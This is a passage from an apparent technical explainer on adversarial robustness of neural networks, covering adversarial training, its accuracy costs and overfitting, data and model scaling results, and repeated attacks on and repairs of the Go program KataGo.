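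In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) also found more than 3,000 dimensions, which suggests that the very high figure for standard networks isn't just a product of the method. They started from training pictures of other classes instead of noise, cut a random flat slice through the space, and searched it for a picture the network would assign to the chosen class. In a room, a line will usually miss another line, but a plane will usually hit it. The number of dimensions a slice needs to reliably meet a region therefore shows how many dimensions the region has.

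But Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend. Networks whose regions had more dimensions were more accurate and better withstood random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. They did not measure robustness to attacks, and they used a threshold of 0.5, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together, the studies suggest that a low dimension is not a general sign of a sound network. Applying the slice method to the 18 networks would show whether the newer trend also appears with that method.

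Salvatore and colleagues predict that no retraining will make a network robust unless it greatly reduces these dimensions. To test whether the link is causal, someone could train networks with a direct penalty on dimension and without adversarial training. If robust accuracy rose, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, and any of the other causes could determine which changes matter. A tilted boundary and a dimpled one both lie close to the photographs, in directions where photographs hardly vary. The huge regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured also fit the dimpled model, because a boundary that follows the sheet leaves a large part of the whole space on the "cat" side.

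Ilyas and Shamir disagree about whether perturbations have to contain information about real photographs. Nakkiran's experiment comes closest to settling this. In the simple version of the dimpled model, any perturbation that crosses the first network's boundary should help a second network to reconstruct that boundary. Nakkiran's perturbations crossed it 98.6 per cent of the time, yet the second network learned nothing useful from them. This favours Ilyas but isn't conclusive, because there are thousands of directions off the sheet and Nakkiran deliberately avoided the ones that networks share. Networks might share those directions because of how training works, rather than because the directions help to identify real cats.

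Unaltered photographs would provide a better test. Researchers could find the directions in which ordinary attacks push photographs, keep only the part of each unaltered photograph that lies along them, and train a new network on that part. If non-robust features are real, the network should classify new photographs well above chance. If Shamir and colleagues are right, the photographs should hardly vary in those directions, so the network would have little to learn. The test would be difficult in practice because the directions change from photograph to photograph.

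Researchers can more easily check whether overfitting is the main cause. If it is, networks trained on more and more ordinary photographs should become robust without being trained on adversarial examples. The feature and dimple explanations both predict that they will not.

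## Retraining on the failures that were found

The defender now has a set of pictures that her network gets wrong, with the right label for each. She can add them to the training set and train the network again. However, "retraining on adversarial examples" can mean several procedures, and how well the retrained network is protected depends on when she computes the examples.

Fixed-set retraining computes adversarial examples once, against the network as it was before retraining, and keeps the same pictures in the training set throughout. Data augmentation adds copies with random changes, such as small rotations or noise, that don't depend on the network. Adversarial training computes new attacks against the current weights at every training step, so the examples change as the network does.

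### What fixed and random examples miss

The toy cat-and-dog classifier shows the trouble with retraining on a fixed set of adversarial examples. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight lowered a cat's score from 0.5 to −0.46. Suppose retraining on that altered cat reverses the signs of a quarter of the weights and leaves the original cat's score at 0.5. The old perturbation now pushes the score down through three quarters of the pixel values and up through the rest, so it lowers the score by only 0.48. The altered cat scores 0.02, and the classifier labels it correctly. But an attacker can compute a new perturbation from the new signs, and its thousands of tiny effects again add up to the full 0.96.

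She could widen the set with attacks built on other networks. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, reports that a network trained this way resisted black-box attacks even on ImageNet. But this training doesn't stop a white-box attacker. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks.

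Training on random changes helps even less against an attacker. Random changes hardly move the toy classifier's score, so it classifies nearly every noisy copy correctly, and training has almost no errors to correct. Augmentation works better on errors that random changes do cause, including many in the rotation tests described earlier, though it barely helped on ImageNet at the worst setting.

### Adversarial training, step by step

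Mądry and colleagues write the defender's goal as a search inside a search:

min over W of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(W, x + δ, y) ], where every value of δ is at most ε in size.

In the inner part, the attacker takes one picture x with the correct label y and looks for the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss L. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights W that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. If the worst loss were close to zero on every picture, no allowed perturbation would fool the network, because no other allowed perturbation gives a higher loss.

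On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and hold the weights fixed.
2. Attack each picture with PGD, taking seven steps of 2 brightness levels from a random starting point within the limit.
3. Run the altered pictures through the network with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
4. Discard the altered pictures and take the next batch, which faces an attack on the new weights.

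Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum and the network's function has kinks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

The method also depends on an inner search that seldom misses a much worse perturbation. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. One run per picture therefore seems to be enough for training. Gradient search could still miss a rare, much worse perturbation.

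The resulting network did far better under attack than ordinary networks do:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, limit 8/255 | Still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, as in training | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network did slightly better against the attack it had trained on (50.0 per cent accuracy) than against a longer one (45.8 per cent). AutoAttack later fooled a network of this kind only slightly more often, so the gain from adversarial training was real. However, more than half the test pictures still had an adversarial example within the limit.

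### What it costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does each update of the weights. With ten attack steps per update, adversarial training therefore takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training with the same number of updates.

"Free" adversarial training, which *SORA* (2026) describes, tries to save some of this computation by using the gradients from a single backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels. It replays each batch several times, and each replay is one more step of the attack.

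In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked only a quarter of the pictures in each batch, mostly those near the decision boundary, where the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label differ least.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Untouched pictures | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| Ten-step attack on every picture | 78.73% | 38.02% |
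| Attack on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Attack on a quarter near the boundary | 79.32% | 40.25% |

This should take about a third as many passes as attacking every picture. Ye and colleagues describe the saving in time as nearly twofold, but their timings are 198.53 minutes and 255.62 minutes, a saving of 22 per cent. The robustness figures may also be overstated. A strong attack normally leaves an undefended network with almost no correct answers, so an accuracy of 11.55 per cent suggests that the attack was fairly weak.

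### Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 95.2 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. In 2025, Ye and colleagues' network lost 10.5 points when they attacked every training picture. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is also less accurate than the best undefended one.

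In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST. With more training pictures, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This loss may be surprising, because some researchers regard adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, since it adds the most confusing copies of the pictures instead of random ones.

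"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" argues that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proves that it is in a made-up problem. Each input belongs to class 1 or −1 and contains one strong number, which equals the class 95 per cent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also contains many weak numbers, say 10,000, each drawn at random with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class 1 or −0.03 for class −1. The sign of a single weak number matches the class only about 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained for high accuracy will rely on it.

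An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 moves the mean of the weak numbers from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then points to the wrong class 99.9 per cent of the time, while the strong number hardly changes.

Combining the strong and weak numbers more cleverly doesn't solve this. When an attack flips the weak numbers of an input whose strong number is right, the result looks exactly like an untouched input from the opposite class whose strong number is wrong, so the classifier must treat the two alike. Such untouched inputs make up 5 per cent of the total. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can get at most one in five of them wrong, so it must follow the weak numbers at least four times in five. It does the same under attack, which limits its robust accuracy to at most 19 per cent (a fifth of 95). With 96 per cent ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent. A classifier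 that uses only the strong number gets 95 per cent on both. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, because they follow from the problem itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that some of the altered inputs in this proof are not proper adversarial examples. If the strong number is already wrong and the attacker reverses the weak ones too, everything in the input indicates the other class. It is then unclear in what sense the old label is still correct.

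*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) questions whether photographs resemble the made-up problem. In the standard image collections it examined, pictures from different classes were rarely close enough for an allowed change to turn one into the other. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and attributes it to current training methods.

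Tsipras and colleagues also acknowledge that people are both accurate and robust on most photographs. They reply that a network may still get part of its score from faint patterns that people ignore, and that it loses that part when training stops it from using them. Andrew Ilyas, who ran the experiments on such patterns described in the last section, told Communications of the ACM, in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, that the lower accuracy may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network does if we expect it to see as people do. The proof shows that a trade-off can exist, but not that one exists for photographs. For now, a defender should expect to lose some accuracy by making a network robust, whichever side is right.

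### Training too long

Adversarially trained networks do worse on new pictures if they train for too long, while ordinary networks usually don't. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured accuracy on attacked test pictures throughout training. They found that it peaked and then fell while the network kept improving on its attacked training pictures, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

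| Pictures | Limit | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Smoother cuts lowered the peak and didn't prevent the decline after it. Larger networks also showed this decline.

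The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights from when robust accuracy peaked. Early stopping gave plain adversarial training most of the improvement that newer methods had seemed to add. TRADES, a variant that balances ordinary and robust errors, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6 per cent, and plain adversarial training reached 56.8 per cent when Rice and colleagues stopped it in time. They also tried penalties on large weights, masking out parts of the training pictures and blending pairs of pictures, but none did better than stopping early. The peak figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the test pictures to choose when to stop. Using a separate set of attacked pictures for that choice would keep the test set for the final measurement.

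### Attacking too cheaply

Training on a single-step attack reduces computation, because each update needs two pairs of passes instead of eleven. But accuracy against the single-step attack can climb quickly while accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) and other papers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes it to gradient masking, which arises here during training because the attack is so simple.

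So recomputing the attack at every training step isn't enough if the attack is too narrow. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure in 2017. They attributed it to single-step attacks producing such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can fit those and little else, much as it would fit a fixed set.

According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, large random starting perturbations help protect single-step training from catastrophic overfitting. But *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that at a limit of 8/255, step sizes above 11/255 still led to a robust accuracy of zero. Its remedy is to run PGD on a batch of training pictures from time to time and stop training if accuracy suddenly falls. This works because the collapse shows even on the training pictures, but it would miss the slower decline that Rice and colleagues found, which appears only on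 pictures outside the training set. The collapse is still a concern in 2026, when *SORA* includes plain single-step training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid it.

### Changes outside the limit

Even a network that trains well learns to resist mainly the changes it trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. It kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack at that limit, but accuracy fell sharply when the attacks could make slightly larger changes.

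Different kinds of change are a bigger problem. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested networks on attacks not used in their training, including four new ones, and found that the usual training within a pixel limit did not provide broad robustness against them. In the rotation tests, such training even lowered worst-case accuracy on MNIST. The defender could add every kind of change she can think of to the inner search, but according to the same paper, existing methods don't scale to many attacks at once. If a sticker made the network misread her stop sign, retraining it within a pixel limit of 8/255 may well not fix that error.

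### The repairs of KataGo

The board game Go provides an unusually full record of people repairing a network, attacking it again and repairing it again. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead. It plays above human level with as few as 64 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack by a second network, trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until the attacker captures it. A human player can avoid losing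 the ring by capturing the small group first.

The first repair resembled fixed-set retraining. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and in December 2022 its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of those games from hand-written positions with such rings. As players found more variants, he raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives each attacker's total compute, including that of any earlier versions it started from, as a share of the compute used to train KataGo.

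| KataGo network | Time spent training on ring positions | New attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Wins, 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The original attacker stopped working, but new versions of the ring attack kept succeeding. Tseng and colleagues also found another weakness in the December 2023 network. It would give away two stones for nothing, apparently because its play relied on a recapture that the rule against repeating a board position forbids. The "gift" attack, which exploits this weakness, won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

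In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training games. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Rerunning only these known attacks would have missed the May network's remaining weakness. Tseng and colleagues adapted an older attacker to that network in 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), less than 1 per cent of the 41,511 used to train KataGo. The adapted attacker won 56 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits.

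They then tried their own repair, which was closer to adversarial training. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained it against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defence round, 18 per cent of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The network quickly learned to win over 95 per cent of games against the current attacker at 256 visits.

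| Attacker against the network after nine rounds | Wins, 512 visits | Wins, 4,096 visits | Wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| New attacker, from an early version of the original | 81% | 4% | – |
| New attacker, from the finished original | 91% | 5% | – |

The last two attackers had never played the networks from earlier rounds. Both failed when KataGo searched more, which shows some progress in the defense. But the ninth-round attacker still won often with about a quarter of the compute used for the defended network, and all three attackers used rings of stones.

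Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Over nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defender took 282. Adversarial training also weakened the network's ordinary play, just as it lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images. At equal search, the defended network lost 66 per cent of games to the undefended network it had started from.

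Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional design, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. They trained a Go network from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attacker adapted to this network won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They also report that a later hybrid of the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

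Wu gave a likely reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work. Rings vary in size, solidity, the state of the group inside and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play hardly ever produces rings, so the network gets little training on them, and it doesn't apply to them what it learned from ordinary fights. An attacker settles on one or two flaws, so training on its games leaves the others unrepaired. Wu thinks the gift attack has a different cause. Its shape is harmless in most games, and the network's predictions don't change when the repetition rule does, so the network has probably overgeneralised from the usual case.

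The newest network in these results is from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, so the results don't show how easily someone could beat it today.

### How far Go is evidence about pictures

In some ways Go should be easier to defend than vision. On average, the program plays far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and a perfect player would be both strong and robust, so the two goals don't have to conflict. The defenders also knew what the weakness looked like. Their failure is a good reason to doubt that a more accurate image network will become robust by itself or after a few rounds of patching.

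But the cause may well be different. KataGo's rings are positions that training rarely covered, which makes them more like an upside-down school bus than a perturbation of 8/255. Attacks on Go also take far more computation. Tseng and colleagues needed hundreds of GPU-days to train a new attacker, so they ran only nine rounds, each against a frozen opponent. An attack on an image takes seconds, and adversarial training repeats it for every batch, tens of thousands of times in a run. The nine rounds were therefore closer to training on nine fixed sets in a row, and their failure is weak evidence of how well full adversarial training can work on images.

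The lesson from game-playing agents that applies best to image networks is how to test a repair. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents in multiplayer games, the robustness gained from retraining also collapsed once attackers trained again under changed conditions. A defender of an image network should likewise compute fresh attacks against the retrained weights before trusting any improvement.

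### Which kind of "fixed" each procedure reaches

Retraining on a fixed set of adversarial examples corrects the network's errors on those examples. It may also defeat the exact attacker that produced them, as it did with KataGo, but not a new attack of the same kind computed against the retrained network. Data augmentation makes errors from random changes rarer, but offers little protection against someone who searches for the worst change.

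Adversarial training goes further, because attacks recomputed against the finished network succeed much less often. This protection holds only within the limit used in training, and only for some pictures. It covered under half of the CIFAR-10 test set in 2017, and about three quarters for the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison. Neither figure is proven, so a stronger attack could lower either one.

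Adversarial training does not even guarantee that the network will handle the failures she started with. The stop sign that prompted this work may be among the quarter of pictures that the network still gets wrong. She should keep her original folder as a separate test and run the finished network on it, alongside the new attacks.

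## How far more data and larger models help

Adversarial training can protect a network on its training pictures but leave it vulnerable on most new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network until it withstood attacks on almost all its training pictures. It classified about 87 per cent of test pictures correctly without an attack, but only 47 per cent under attack. More data is the usual remedy for such a gap between training and test accuracy.

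### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the need for data can be much greater for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, using a simple artificial problem. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to a class y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

x = y · θ + σ · g,

where θ is a fixed list that the learner doesn't know, with numbers of typical size 1, and g is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every position. The noise level σ can be as high as a constant times the fourth root of d.

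Suppose d is 10,000, every number in θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. Each number in an input is then mostly noise. But a learner who has seen one example of class 1 can use it as a template. The learner multiplies each number in a new input by the template's number in the same position and adds up the products. For a new input of class 1, the total averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600 either way, so its sign is nearly always right.

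Suppose an attacker can shift every number in the input by up to 0.25. The template's numbers have an average size of about 4.07, nearly all of it noise. If the attacker pushes each input number against the template's sign, the total falls by 10,000 × 4.07 × 0.25, or about 10,200. That cancels the typical total, so the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner instead averages 25 examples, the template's noise level is 1. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 2,900, and the classifier still answers correctly.

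A noisy template still classifies ordinary inputs accurately because its errors across 10,000 positions mostly cancel. An attacker makes these errors add up, so a robust learner needs a much cleaner template. The number of examples needed grows with σ², and so with the square root of d when the noise is as high as the problem allows.

The theorem makes this precise. One example is enough for an ordinary error of 1 per cent. For any limit ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of 1 per cent. No method can do much better. If θ is itself random, σ is a suitable constant times the fourth root of d, and the number of examples n satisfies

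n ≤ c · ε² · √d / log d,

where c is another constant, then every learning method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well.

In the proof, the learner's best estimate of each number in θ after a few training examples is small, because the noise is much larger than the number. If all the estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract them from inputs of class 1 and add them to inputs of class −1. No one who has seen only those training examples could then tell the two classes apart. One fixed shift per class defeats every learning method, so the attack also transfers from one method to another.

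Unlike Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, this one has a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. The learner only needs enough examples to find it.

The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which every number is 1 or −1. A classifier can round each number to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robustness. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a fixed layer that rounded pixels in a similar way greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. Robustness on photographs seems to need extra data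 too, though the theorem doesn't give an amount.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

The extra pictures may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that robustness mainly requires a network to give the same answer for a picture and its near neighbours, and that an ordinary network can provide that answer accurately enough. They train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures, use it to label the new ones, and apply adversarial training to both sets. In the Gaussian problem, they prove that this method achieves robustness with no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires, although the number of unlabelled examples needed still grows with √d.

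Adding 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 55.4 to 62.5 per cent under the strongest attack tested. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 84.9 to 89.7 per cent. The first 100,000 pictures gave about half the improvement. On SVHN, with a limit of 4/255, adding 531,000 unlabelled pictures raised robust accuracy from 75.3 to 86.0 per cent, and using their true labels raised it only to 86.4.

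The same pictures gave no protection without adversarial training. An ordinary network trained on all 550,000 classified 96.4 per cent of untouched test pictures correctly, but none under attack. In the Gaussian problem, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough examples, but ordinarily trained networks evidently don't, at least with eleven times the data. This is evidence against overfitting as the main cause of adversarial examples, because if it were, more ordinary photographs should help by themselves. CLIP's 400 million or more training pictures also didn't shrink the huge regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

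The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced it with pictures from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Robust accuracy reached 66.10 per cent, compared with 57.14 per cent for the best earlier network trained without outside data and 65.87 per cent for the best earlier network trained with it.

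Pictures generated from the training set add no new facts about cats, but they do provide new inputs on which the network can be trained to keep its answer steady. Rotated or cropped copies are too close to the originals to do this well. Even very blurry pictures, drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. According to Gowal and colleagues, generated pictures should help if the network that labels them is accurate, the generator rarely produces pictures that fool that network, and the generator can produce the full range of real pictures.

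Better generators helped further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model and changed little else. The table shows their results and earlier ones for the same network design, WideResNet-70-16.

| Generated pictures | Passes through the data | Untouched pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
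| 100 million, older generator | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million, newer generator | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

A pass here means training on 50,000 pictures, however many the generator made. Training time grew along with the number of pictures, so the last three rows don't show the effect of data alone. In a smaller network, 20 million pictures and 2,400 passes gave 67.31 per cent, slightly more than 50 million pictures and 1,600 passes did. The two rows with 2,000 passes are a fairer comparison of the generators, and there the newer one gained 4.58 points with half as many pictures. It also removed the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues had found.

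Besides supplying more images, a diffusion model can help through its internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from also training the classifier to match them.

### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Robust networks may also need to be larger. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, summarises theory in which a network needs more parameters to keep its output more stable under small changes to its input. A defender with a fixed budget then has to choose between a larger network and more training images.

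Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this trade-off. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, using generators of varying quality, and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss, which combines errors on untouched and attacked pictures. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains no matter how large N and D become. Higher-quality generated pictures lower both B and E.

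According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the pictures are good. Earlier researchers had used networks too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights reached a robust accuracy of 71.59 per cent, about a point more than Wang and colleagues' network, which had 267 million weights and used the same amount of training computation. Training with more computation and 300 million different generated pictures gave an accuracy of 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent on untouched pictures.

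The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated pictures. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the 73.71 per cent network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. A forecast this far beyond the measurements could be badly wrong, but it doesn't have to be exact to show that current methods can't close the gap by scaling alone.

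To see whether people face a similar limit, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46 per cent. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these invalid pictures, most of the labellers chose the same wrong label as the network.

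Such pictures don't meet the verbal definition of an adversarial example. A change of up to 8/255 is usually too small to alter what a picture shows, but to fool a robust network, an attack has to make the picture resemble another class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 per cent. The flaw in the test therefore explains some of the remaining gap, but not most of it.

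The close match between the two figures of about 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The network got 632 test pictures wrong before the attack, and some of those may have been hard for people too. The attacks were also aimed at this network. Attacks on a better network would be different, and might make more or fewer pictures invalid.

Progress has slowed since then. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28 per cent, only 1.6 points more than Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024. In the two and a half years before that, the best result had risen by more than seven points. Diminishing returns or a loss of interest in the benchmark could explain the slowdown. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks, including one from the 2024 study, and found that robust networks still differ from people in more than their error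 rates. Among the pictures that a network calls "cat", the main directions of variation matched those of real cat pictures hardly better than chance.

### Thirty-six networks and six kinds of change

All these results come from adversarial training on small pictures. Most networks in use have had no such training, but many have learned from far more photographs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 of them, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet photographs in six ways:

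- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture;
- semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons;
- the object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background;
- blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortion;
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the object.

These are black-box attacks in a weak sense, since nobody searched for the version of each picture that would fool a given network. The results measure how well networks classify strange pictures, but not how well they resist a perturbation computed against them.

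Averaged over the six kinds of change, the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent followed the line

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training pictures).

A tenfold increase in the number of pictures was associated with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But networks with more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers fitted data and network size together, ten times the data was associated with a reduction of only 0.46 points, and ten times the weights with a reduction of 12.53 points.

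The smaller figure may understate the effect of data. The table shows some of the networks, with the rate the line predicts for each from the number of pictures alone.

| Network | Training pictures | Weights | ASR | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1.14 billion | 10.3% | 29.8% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 198 million | 16.8% | 32.9% |
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million | 86 million | 25.4% | 36.3% |
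| BEiTv2-B, more data | 14 million | 86 million | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L | 400 million | 428 million | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L, more data | 2.5 billion | 428 million | 24.3% | 25.8% |

BEiTv2 and MetaCLIP each have two versions of the same size trained on different amounts of data. Within these pairs, the improvement is about 5.0 and 3.5 points, respectively, for each tenfold increase in data, much more than the 0.46 points in the fit for all 36 networks. Two pairs are little evidence, but they suggest that the fit mixes the effects of data quantity and quality. Many of the largest training sets came from the web with little selection. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully chosen set, did best of all, and two SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close.

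The line also gives a rough idea of how much data a target would take. For an attack success rate of 5 per cent,

log₁₀(training pictures) = (55.53 − 5) / 3.16 ≈ 16,

or about 10¹⁶ pictures, some 450,000 times the largest training set in the study. This is only an illustration, because small changes in the fit move the answer enormously. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines to networks with and without web-collected data. Those lines put the same target at about 6 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹³ pictures. The two-variable formula, for a network with a billion weights, puts it at about 10⁴³.

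The same formula fails for the largest network in the study, PaliGemma, which has 2.9 billion weights and learned from 22 billion pictures. It predicts a rate of about 14 per cent, but PaliGemma's results on four of the six kinds of change are enough to put its average over all six above 24 per cent. This casts doubt on the formula's prediction that, with the same number of pictures, about 16 billion weights would be enough for a rate of 5 per cent.

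Training on the changes themselves worked better, within limits. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a ResNet50 on ImageNet with polygon masks laid over half of the pictures. The protection carried over to new shapes but not to new colours. Masks made of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons fooled the original network on 38.7 and 46.8 per cent of pictures, and fooled each of the three retrained versions on fewer than 16 per cent. The version trained on one colour scheme did worse on two others, and adding a second scheme to the training reduced the problem with a third but didn't remove it. Accuracy on untouched pictures also fell, from 80 per cent to between 75 and 77.

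A defender could add more colours, but she would have to think of each kind of variation herself. Without special practice, six people correctly labelled 93.3 per cent of pictures under the hardest mask, compared with 87.2 per cent for a retrained network and 26.2 per cent for the original. Each person saw only 25 pictures at that level, so the small gap between people and the retrained network is uncertain.

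### More computation when answering

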